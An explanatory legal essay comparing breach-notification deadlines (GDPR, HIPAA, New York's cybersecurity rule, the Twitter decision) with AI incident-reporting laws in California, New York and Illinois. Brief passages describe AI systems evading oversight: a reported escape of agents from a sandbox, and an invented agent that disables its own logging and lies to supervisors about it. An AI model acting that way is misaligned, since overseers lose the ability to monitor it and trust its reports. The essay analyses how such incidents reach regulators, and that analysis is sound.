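# What data breach notification law teaches about deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents

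## The reporting duties and their deadlines

Data breach notification laws require organisations to report when they lose control of personal information. If a hacker copies a hospital's patient records, for example, the hospital must tell a public authority, the patients, or both, usually within a set time. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers must tell the state about any "critical safety incident" involving one of their models. California allows 15 days, and the other two states allow 72 hours.

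Both fields use knowledge-triggered deadlines, which start running when the organisation learns of the incident, regardless of when it began. The reason is that nobody can report an incident nobody has noticed. The weakness is that an organisation has considerable control over what it notices and when. Breach laws have applied to holders of personal data for over two decades, long enough to see how firms behave, while AI developers have worked under such deadlines for little more than a year. The two sets of rules are closely alike. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a guide to the newest of the three state laws, compares that law's reporting rules to state breach laws, with a short window, prescribed contents and less time for more serious events.

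### Breach notification from California to the GDPR

California passed the first breach notification statute, SB 1386, in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business that held computerised personal information about Californians had to tell them if an unauthorised person had acquired it, or if the business reasonably believed so. The duty began on "discovery" of the breach, but the statute set no fixed number of days. The business had to act "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", with allowance for police investigations and for finding out how far the breach went. Other states copied the idea, and by 2018 all fifty had such a law. California had no fixed limit until 2026, when it began requiring notice to residents within 30 days.

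The 2002 law required notice only to the people affected, so that they could protect themselves, for example by cancelling a stolen card. Notice to a regulator lets a public body check what the organisation is doing, warn others and spot patterns across many firms. In 2012 California added a requirement to send a copy of the notice to its Attorney General for larger breaches, but the European Union gave priority to notifying the regulator.

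The European Union's rule is Article 33 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller must notify its supervisory authority, the national body that enforces the GDPR, of a personal data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The 72 hours are an outer limit, so a controller that could have reported on the first day should have reported then. The limit is somewhat flexible, but a controller that misses it must still report and give reasons for the delay.

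The one exception is that the controller need not notify if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. This wording makes reporting the default and requires a justification for not reporting. *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a practitioner's guide by Thomas Helbing, defines a breach broadly as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition covers both ransomware attacks and misdirected emails.

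The rest of Article 33 deals with what happens around the deadline:

- A "processor", a company such as a cloud host that handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller of a breach without undue delay. It has no 72-hour limit of its own.
- The notification must describe the breach, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. It must also give a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes.
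- If the controller cannot supply all this at once, it may send the information in phases.
- The controller must document every personal data breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check its decisions later.

Article 34 covers notice to the people affected and sets a higher threshold. Thomas Helbing explains that companies must notify the authority if a breach poses a risk, but must also notify individuals only if the risk is high. European regulators therefore hear about many breaches that the public never hears about. Failure to notify can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and Helbing notes that regulators can punish it separately from the poor security that let the breach happen.

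The state AI laws adopt the part of this model that requires notice to regulators. None of them requires a developer to tell the people an incident has harmed, and all three exempt incident reports from public records requests. The public gets an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The breach record is therefore useful for AI deadlines mostly where it covers notice to authorities. Evidence that consumers ignore breach letters, for example, has little relevance.

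### Four parts of the time to report

A deadline in a statute covers only a piece of the time that passes between an incident and a report. That time has four parts:

- D, the detection lag: from the start of the incident to the first signal that someone in the organisation sees.
- A, awareness: from that signal to the point at which the organisation counts as knowing about the incident.
- C, classification: from awareness to a decision that the incident meets the legal definition of a reportable one.
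- R, filing: from that decision to the moment the report reaches the authority.

The total is T = D + A + C + R. Under Article 33, the 72-hour period starts at awareness, so the law limits C + R to 72 hours. It sets no limit on D + A.

In an invented case, an intruder gets into a company's customer database on 1 March. A monitoring tool raises an alert on 30 April, so D is 60 days. An analyst confirms the intrusion on 5 May, so A is 5 days. The company takes one day to assess the risk and another to write and send the notification. The authority receives it on 7 May, 67 days after the breach began and one day before the deadline. The 72-hour limit applied only to the last two of those 67 days, so a 48-hour limit would not have made the notification any earlier.

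In real incidents the parts overlap, because an analyst who is still confirming an intrusion is usually starting to judge how bad it is. The GDPR also splits classification between A and C. The controller must largely settle whether the event is a personal data breach before it can be aware of one, so that work falls in A. It then assesses whether the breach poses a risk in C, after the notification period has started.

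The trigger determines how much of T the law controls. If the clock starts when the organisation "determines" that a reportable incident has occurred, classification is already over and the deadline limits only R. An organisation could then take a month to decide and still file on time. A clock that starts when the organisation has enough facts for a reasonable belief is harder to delay, because it can start before anyone reaches a formal conclusion. Courts and regulators can also interpret "aware" so that the deadline covers part of A. A trigger that depends on knowledge does not cover D unless the law treats an organisation as knowing what it should have found out.

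### What counts as a critical safety incident

The clock in an AI law runs only for events that meet the definition, and all three states use the same one. It comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The official text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

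1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Whoever copies them has the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Someone dies or suffers bodily injury because a frontier model is out of control.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

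Two of the four depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

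Most of this definition applies only after someone has been hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the theft would not be reportable as a weights incident until it led to death or injury. Loss of control is also reportable only after harm, though a single injured person is enough. Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm, so it is the only one through which a state would routinely hear of a near miss. Its conditions are strict, and a model that escapes its test environment without deceiving anyone at the company seems to fall outside it. This gap is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (LawAI, 2026).

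The statute also does not make clear how much harm must occur before an incident falls in the catastrophic-risk category. On one reading, the risk has "materialised" only once more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage has passed $1 billion. On another, any harm counts if it comes from the kind of event that could have caused harm on that scale. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that does $20 million of damage is reportable only on the second reading.

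Summaries of the law often omit these conditions. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, extends loss of control to cases where only property is lost, and MS Law Group lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable without mentioning injury. The confusion may come partly from a second, wider definition in the whistleblower chapter of the same act. That definition includes weights incidents that cause only property loss, and the models need not be above the computing threshold, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. But it helps decide which employees have whistleblower protection and does not affect what a developer must report.

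Article 33 of the GDPR requires controllers to report a personal data breach unless the risk is low, whereas SB 53 makes severity part of the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer can argue that it has not discovered such an incident, and that the reporting deadline has not started to run, until it has established that an injury happened and that the model's conduct or stolen weights led to it. Doubt about the facts is therefore more likely to lead to a report under the GDPR and to further investigation under SB 53.

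### The AI deadlines side by side

The table gives the three state laws and the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
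| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
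| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice for general-purpose AI | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident (code) | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm (code) | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Act) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Establishing a likely causal link, and in any case becoming aware of the incident | At once on finding the link, and at most 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |

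California's deadline is the longest of the three states', and its trigger is the vaguest because SB 53 does not define "discovering". The 15 days cover C + R if they start when the developer learns of the event, but only R if they start when it recognises that the event meets the four-part definition.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amended wording, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the reporting clock can start with either a determination that a safety incident occurred or facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. Those facts will normally arrive before a formal determination, so the deadline based on them should expire first. If a developer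 could pick the later deadline, the reasonable-belief trigger would serve no purpose. Still, the drafters did not write "whichever is earlier" here, though they used nearly those words in the same act for the renewal of company registrations, and a developer's lawyers could argue that the later deadline applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief trigger. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

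The 24-hour duty applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. Outside the deception category, this means that harm must have happened before the 24-hour period can start. Reporting an urgent danger that has not yet hurt anyone is mostly left to the developer's judgment or to other laws.

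The state reporting forms require less detail than Article 33. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of the model was involved. It need not describe likely consequences or remedies, though it may file an amended report when it learns more. The state laws also don't expressly require a developer to record incidents it decides are below the reporting threshold, as the GDPR does for unreported breaches, so an official who later wants to check that decision may find no record of it. Unlike a data processor under the GDPR, a cloud provider or outside tester who sees the first sign of trouble has no duty to tell the developer.

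Every frontier developer has to report, but in all three states the civil penalty for not reporting applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. For the smallest of these, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, a tenth of the GDPR's 2%, and the percentage is lower for larger companies.

The European duties differ in whom they bind. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the frontier models sold in Europe. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The specific deadlines come from the July 2025 code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily as a way to show compliance. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of a serious disruption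 of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured, so a European office could learn of a theft within five days when no American state had a right to be told.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will more often bind companies that build products on AI models than the models' developers. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, incident reporting will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in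 the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same December 2027 date for the Annex III rules in general.

Other references still show the original date of 2 August 2026. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it for the whole article, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives it for regulated products. The conflict may matter less than it seems, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems and has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The table therefore uses the later dates.

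The American part of the table may not last either. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would turn the three-state regime into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Each state already has a procedure that lets a developer satisfy the state's reporting duty by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal one, though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government.

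## When an organisation counts as knowing

California's 15 days start when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours start when it "determines" that one has occurred or has enough facts to believe so, and the European code's deadlines start when it becomes "aware" of one. Breach laws have used all of these words or similar ones. The choice of word can move a due date by more than the difference in length between two deadlines, because it affects how much of A (awareness) and C (classification) an organisation can finish before any time limit applies.

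### Awareness as reasonable certainty

The GDPR does not define "aware". The working definition comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treat a controller as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

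A controller can be aware of a breach while knowing little about its consequences. If an employee loses an unencrypted USB key, the controller may never find out whether anyone read the files, but it is aware from the moment it realises the key is gone, because it has certainly lost the data. If an outsider writes in with proof of having received a customer's data by mistake, the controller is aware at once. But if it detects a possible intrusion into its network, it becomes aware only when it has checked its systems and found that the intruder compromised personal data.

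Between the first alert and that point, the EDPB allows "a short period of investigation", during which the controller does not count as aware. Nobody has specified how long "short" is. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a response to the board's consultation, Tavares asked what "short" meant and called "aware" "a bit vague". The board was consulting on a separate question, about companies based outside Europe, and left the passage unchanged.

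The controller must start investigating as soon as possible, though, and should normally finish soon after the alert. If it acts slowly and a breach did occur, the authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines*, a law firm's note on a companion set of guidelines, quotes the board as writing that notification "does not need to be postponed" until the controller has fully assessed the risk to people. The firm advises clients that they probably can't delay notification by waiting for the full assessment.

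When a processor holds the data, the EDPB considers the controller "in principle" aware of the breach once the processor has informed it. Read literally, that would let a group of companies delay the start of the 72-hour deadline by passing news slowly between its companies.

### Discovery and determination in two American rules

American health privacy law can start the notification period much earlier. Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind "covered entities", chiefly health care providers and insurers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a covered entity discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The second condition is constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats an organisation as knowing what it should have found out. The current text in eCFR, the government's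 online edition, is the same.

Under HIPAA, an organisation counts as knowing about a breach if any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Without that exception, a hospital would "discover" every theft by an insider as it happened. If a nurse notices that a colleague has been browsing patients' files, the hospital's notification period starts, even if the nurse tells no one.

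A contractor that handles patient data has its own duty to tell the covered entity, such as a hospital, about a breach, and eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* applies the same diligence test to the contractor. If the contractor is the hospital's agent under the federal common law of agency, what it knows counts as the hospital's knowledge. Otherwise, the time limit for the hospital generally starts when the contractor notifies it.

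HIPAA's trigger is the only one compared here that can plainly start the clock during D, the detection lag. Suppose a hospital's access logs show an intruder in March and nobody reads them until August. A regulator can argue that a diligent hospital would have read them, so the hospital counts as having discovered the breach in March. The drawback is that the start date is uncertain, because it depends on what a careful organisation would have noticed, and people decide that afterwards, when they already know there was something to notice. The time limit is also generous. According to D3Rx's *HIPAA Individual Breach Notification (45 CFR 164.404)*, a covered entity must tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovery.

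The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers, starts the clock only once a firm has reached a conclusion. Its cybersecurity rule gives firms 72 hours to report "after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred", as quoted in a checklist by the law firm Pillsbury.

The department adopted that wording in response to complaints from industry. According to NYDFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, which covers the original version of the rule, commenters said that 72 hours was too short because a firm is still gathering facts in the first days of an attack. The department kept the 72 hours, which it thought essential to protect the markets, but revised the rule so that they run from a determination. Other commenters asked for a time limit on identifying a breach. The department did not add one,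 and so gave up much of its control over when the 72 hours begin.

A firm can have a good deal to determine. The incident may have happened at an affiliate or an outside supplier, under NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023). It must also have one of several effects, which Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a trade association's guide for insurance agencies, puts in plain language. The firm has to notify some other government body, or the incident is reasonably likely to do material harm to an important part of its operations, or ransomware has got into a material part of its systems. Whether harm is likely and material is a matter of judgment, and lawyers typically take part in making it. (The US securities regulator's rule for listed companies waits for a similar judgment, that an incident is material to investors.)

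Levine's *Reading the Fine Print* quotes the department's 2023 statement that the notification timeframes "should not be delayed for any reason" and its assurance that a first notice may contain limited information. But a firm that has not yet made a determination can reply that no timeframe has begun.

### Twitter, December 2018 to January 2019

Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR has no sentence about reasonable diligence, so a company could try to read "aware" almost as narrowly as "determining". Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected one such attempt in its December 2020 decision *In the matter of Twitter International Company*. This is the most useful breach decision for AI developers on this point, because it reconstructs who knew what on each day.

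Twitter International Company, in Dublin, was the controller for European users, and its American parent, Twitter Inc., was its processor. A contractor ran Twitter Inc.'s "bug bounty" programme, through which outside researchers report flaws, and a second contractor, an IT security company, sorted the reports. The flaw affected users of the Android app who had "protected" their tweets so that only approved followers could read them. If they changed their email address, the tweets became public without their knowledge.

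A code change on 4 November 2014 had introduced the bug, so it went undetected for just over four years. Twitter identified 88,726 affected users in the European Economic Area. It believed there were more, but its logs went back only to September 2017.

| Date | Contractors and Twitter Inc. (US processor) | Twitter International (Irish controller) |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 26 December | The security contractor receives the bug report | Unaware |
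| Sat 29 December | The contractor assesses the report, labels it low risk and sends Twitter Inc. a ticket | Unaware |
| 30 December to 1 January | Nobody in Twitter Inc.'s security team reviews the ticket over the weekend and New Year | Unaware |
| Wed 2 January | The security team reads the ticket and decides that it may be a privacy problem | Unaware |
| Thu 3 January | Twitter Inc.'s lawyers conclude that it may be a personal data breach and ask for the incident response plan | Unaware |
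| Fri 4 January | The response team opens an incident ticket but does not add the data protection officer to it | Unaware |
| Mon 7 January | A member of Twitter Inc.'s legal team mentions the incident at a weekly meeting, at 18:00 GMT | The data protection officer hears of it, asks for the file and joins an incident meeting that night |
| Tue 8 January | | The company notifies the Commission at 18:08 GMT |

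On 4 January, Twitter Inc.'s response team made the small mistake of not adding the data protection officer, who oversees the company's compliance with the GDPR, to the ticket. The company's written procedure required this step, which would have sent an automatic alert. The team saw that lawyers were already involved and assumed that the legal steps had been taken care of.

The outcome depended on when the 72 hours began. If they began at the meeting on 7 January, the deadline was the evening of 10 January and Twitter had reported almost two days early. If they began on 3 January, the deadline was 6 January, including the weekend, and the report was about two days late.

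Twitter's own notification form pointed to the earlier date. In it, Twitter wrote that "we" had received the bug report on 26 December and that the notification was late because nobody had appreciated how severe the issue was until 3 January. Twitter argued that the Irish company had learned of the breach on 7 January, and so had reported in time, only after the investigator asked which company "we" meant. It said the form reflected an internal target of reporting within 72 hours of anyone in the group confirming a breach, which it understood to be stricter than the GDPR.

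The Commission accepted that the Irish company actually became aware of the breach on 7 January, but held that it ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest. It reasoned that a controller is responsible for GDPR compliance even when a processor handles data on its behalf, so the controller must make sure that the processor will tell it about breaches in time for it to report them. If that arrangement works, the controller becomes aware when the processor tells it, as in the EDPB's guidelines. If the arrangement is defective, or the processor's staff fail to follow it even once, the controller has "constructive awareness" through the processor. Twitter Inc.'s lawyers had recognised a possible breach on 3 January, so the Irish company should have been told that day.

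Twitter objected that this amounted to strict liability, because every controller would be deemed to know whatever its processor knew. The Commission answered that a controller with a working process still gets the later date. That is true, but a controller whose process has worked will seldom need to argue about dates, so the later date helps companies in Twitter's position least. The Commission's stronger argument was that if a controller had to report only after its processor had done its own duty, a breakdown between the two would excuse the controller, even though the controller is supposed to prevent such breakdowns.

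Two parts of the Commission's reasoning bear directly on AI developers. Twitter maintained that its lawyers had found only that the issue "may" or "might" be a personal data breach. The Commission took that as the point of reasonable certainty anyway. Staff already knew what the bug did and only its legal classification was unsettled, so the lawyers' cautious wording did not postpone the date of awareness. The Commission also rejected the holidays as a reason for leaving the ticket unread from 29 December to 2 January, since Twitter's service had kept running and its users were still exposed. Even so, it did not move the date of awareness to before 3 January.

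Twitter was fined $500,000, or about €450,000. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021) makes clear that the fine was for late notification and poor record-keeping, not for the bug itself. Twitter had not recorded why the news took so long to reach Dublin or how it had assessed the risk to users. Its defence depended on when its data protection officer learned of the breach, but the officer had heard of it in conversation, so there was no written record.

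The Commission's investigator had concluded from this that it was impossible to establish whether Twitter had met the deadline. The chronology in the table therefore comes largely from Twitter's submissions, parts of which changed. Twitter first said the contractor had departed from the agreed process by waiting to assess the report, but later said the wait was within the contract. It also changed the date it gave for the security team's first call to the lawyers from 3 January to 2 January. The Commission did not think the change of date affected its findings.

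Competition Policy International's *EU Fines Twitter $550K For GDPR Violations* reports that after the decision, Twitter's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, blamed staffing between Christmas and New Year for the company missing the 72-hour deadline. His explanation is closer to the one in the original form than to the argument Twitter had made in the inquiry. (The figure in the headline appears to be the euro amount converted back into dollars.)

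Lawyers at Covington & Burling, quoted by the blogger Dissent (2020) in *Twitter Fine*, thought the decision most relevant to European companies that rely on a parent in the United States to process their data. The decision is one authority's reading of one regulation, and no American court has to follow it. It is useful for the AI laws because similar facts could easily arise at a developer where a security team, a safety team and a legal team each know part of what happened.

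### One incident under each wording

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". "Discovering" has at least three possible readings.

Under the event reading, the developer only needs to have learned what happened. Under the classification reading, it must also have recognised that the event meets the definition, which for a deceptive model includes finding that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A constructive reading would start the 15 days when a diligent developer would have found out, as HIPAA does.

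The rest of the section gives the event reading some support. A developer may amend its report if it "discovers information about a critical safety incident after filing", so the drafters expected early reports to rest on incomplete knowledge. A developer facing a $1 million penalty would answer that this provision still assumes the developer knew a critical safety incident had occurred, even if it lacked details, and that legislators who want a lower threshold can write one into the law, as New York's did.

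The constructive reading, which treats an organisation as knowing what diligence would have revealed, has the weakest legal support. HIPAA's drafters had to write this meaning into the definition of "discovered", and California's drafters included no such wording. The Irish Commission applied constructive awareness under the GDPR without express wording, but it could rely on the regulation's broad duties of accountability and security.

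New York's RAISE Act, in the wording given by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or on "learning facts" that would justify a reasonable belief that one has. The first trigger resembles the one in the DFS cybersecurity rule, and the new office that will receive the reports is part of DFS. The second fixes the weakness in that rule, because the developer's time can run out while it is still deliberating. It is also objective, since the facts must justify a reasonable belief whether or not the developer has formed one. But the developer must have learned those facts. Facts it would have found by looking harder don't count, so the test is less demanding than HIPAA's and close to the EDPB's reasonable certainty.

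An invented example shows how much the readings differ. On day 0, a developer's monitoring software raises an alert about an AI agent, and the engineer on duty glances at it and leaves it in a queue. On day 4, the engineer escalates it to the safety team, which confirms the same day that the agent, during ordinary work, switched off part of its own logging and gave its supervisors a false account of what it had done. On day 11, after a review with the lawyers, the company classifies the event as a critical safety incident in the deception category.

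Assume that a proper check on day 0 would have taken an afternoon, and that the facts confirmed on day 4 are enough for a reasonable belief. Measured from the alert, A is 4 days and C is 7 days. If L is the time limit in the law, the report is due on:

- day L, where constructive knowledge is enough;
- day A + L, where the trigger is awareness or reasonable belief;
- day A + C + L, where the trigger is a determination.

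The next table applies the breach rules by analogy, since no personal data is involved. Its last column gives every law the same 72-hour limit, to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the limit.

| Wording | Clock starts | Report due | Due if every limit were 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: known, or would have been with reasonable diligence | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 3 |
| GDPR: aware | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 7 |
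| DFS cybersecurity rule: determining | Day 11 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| SB 53, constructive reading | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 3 |
| SB 53, event reading | Day 4 | Day 19 | Day 7 |
| SB 53, classification reading | Day 11 | Day 26 | Day 14 |
| RAISE Act: reasonable belief | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| RAISE Act: determination | Day 11 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Illinois SB 315: reasonable belief | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 7 |

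California's due date varies by 11 days depending on what "discovering" means, and even the strictest reading gives a later date than New York's reasonable-belief test. Under HIPAA, the reporting period starts earliest, but the due date is by far the latest.

The gap also grows with the length of the review. If classification took 40 days instead of seven, the report would still be due on day 7 under the reasonable-belief test, but on day 47 under a 72-hour determination rule and on day 59 under the classification reading of SB 53.

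The GDPR row may be too favourable to the company. The alert sat in a queue for four days, about as long as Twitter Inc. left the ticket unread over New Year. A supervisory authority could find that the short investigation should have ended well before day 4.

In the reasonable-belief rows, too, a developer could dispute when the reporting period starts. Experts can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could say that the facts bearing on that question emerged only during the review, for instance on day 9, which would make the report due on day 12. This is harder to argue about an injury because it is a plainer fact, although the developer might still dispute whether the model caused it.

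The GDPR's meaning of "aware" is the obvious one to use in interpreting the European code of practice, but the EU AI Office is not bound to adopt the EDPB's definition.

### Whose knowledge counts in a lab

The three state laws refer to a "frontier developer" discovering, determining or learning something. A company can only do these things through people, but none of the reporting provisions identifies which people. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so no penalty case has yet tested their wording.

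In New York, the DFS could settle the matter before or after that date because it has broad power to make rules "as needed", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm notes that California's law gives the agency in charge no comparable power. If a Californian developer disputes the date, a court will probably have to decide.

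If the engineer in the example instead confirmed the deception on day 0 and told nobody until day 4, the company would have known on day 0 under HIPAA's rule. American agency law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so a state could argue for the same result under "learning facts". The developer would answer that the facts have to reach somebody who can recognise what they mean together.

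The Twitter decision gives the developer some support. According to Twitter's last account, the engineer who read the ticket on 2 January noticed the effect on personal data and contacted the lawyers that day, but the Commission counted from the lawyers' assessment on 3 January. However, the two dates were only one day apart, and the Commission could find the notification late without using the earlier one.

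An incident that a safety team notices first is an easier case for a regulator, because recognising such incidents is part of the team's job. New York also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If the framework says the safety team will alert the lawyers within a day and the team takes a week, the facts are close to those of the Twitter case. The state can also seek a penalty for breaking the framework, regardless of when the reporting deadline began to run, so a developer's lawyers may well conclude that the framework should promise as little as possible about timing.

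Software is not a "person" whose knowledge HIPAA would attribute to a hospital, so an unread alert from an automated monitor does not give the hospital actual knowledge. But reasonable diligence would turn up the alert. The EDPB reaches a similar result by expecting controllers to have tools that generate alerts from their logs and to act on "any initial alert". A developer has a better defence under New York's wording, because it can argue that it has not learned what only its software recorded.

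That defence is harder to accept when the monitor is a language model that reads an agent's transcripts and reports its findings in plain English, work an engineer used to do. If an engineer's written finding would start the reporting period but the same finding from a model would not, a developer could postpone its deadlines by automating the job and taking longer to read the output. None of the three reporting provisions mentions this possibility.

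The nearest precedent for an outside evaluator is Twitter's contractors. One of them had the bug report on 26 December and had assessed it by 29 December, but the Commission did not treat either date as the start of Twitter's awareness. Under HIPAA, whether an evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's would depend on whether the evaluator is the developer's agent. An evaluator that tests a model under the developer's direction might be an agent, while an independent institute that chooses its own tests would probably not be.

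Once the evaluator sends its evidence to the developer, the developer can hardly dispute that it knows. In the EDPB's example of an outsider who supplies proof of a breach, "there can be no doubt" that the controller is aware. Until then, the developer does not know, and no statute requires the evaluator to tell it. The developer can require notice by contract, as the EDPB suggests controllers do with their processors. An evaluator could also report directly to the state, because the reporting channels that California and New York require must be open to members of the public. Such a report would not start the developer's reporting period, but it would give an official a dated record to compare with the developer's account of when it found out.

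## Whether reporting duties make organisations look harder

A knowledge-triggered deadline does little by itself to shorten the detection lag, D. But a duty to report changes what an organisation gains or loses by finding an incident, which can change how hard it looks for one.

### Two opposed incentives

A duty to disclose makes incidents more expensive. A breached company has to pay for letters, call centres and often credit monitoring, and it may lose customers or face lawsuits. It can avoid these costs by preventing breaches, as legislators hoped, or by not finding out about them.

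The choice depends largely on whether the incident would come to light anyway. Suppose that one has already happened, and let:

- b be what the organisation gains by finding it, for example by stopping it sooner, minus the cost of looking;
- k be the cost of reporting it;
- q be the chance that someone else exposes it if the organisation does not look;
- s be the extra cost of such exposure, for example a penalty for negligence.

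An organisation that looks ends up with b − k, and one that doesn't look can expect to lose q(k + s), so looking is better when b + qs > (1 − q)k.

If b is $2 million, k is $5 million and s is $3 million, the organisation breaks even on looking when the chance of outside exposure is 37.5%. At 80%, it is $3.4 million better off looking, and at 10%, it is $2.2 million worse off. Without a duty to report, k would be zero and the organisation would always look, because finding the incident is worth $2 million to it.

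A low q also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, because an organisation that neither looks for them nor hears about them from outsiders rarely faces the consequences of disclosure. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many engineers to look anyway.

### What happened after American states passed breach laws

Researchers have had to test these incentives indirectly because they can't count breaches that nobody noticed. Counts of reported breaches are a poor guide. Romanosky and colleagues point out in the working version of their identity theft study that firms start reporting when a law obliges them to, so breaches appear to increase even if security is improving.

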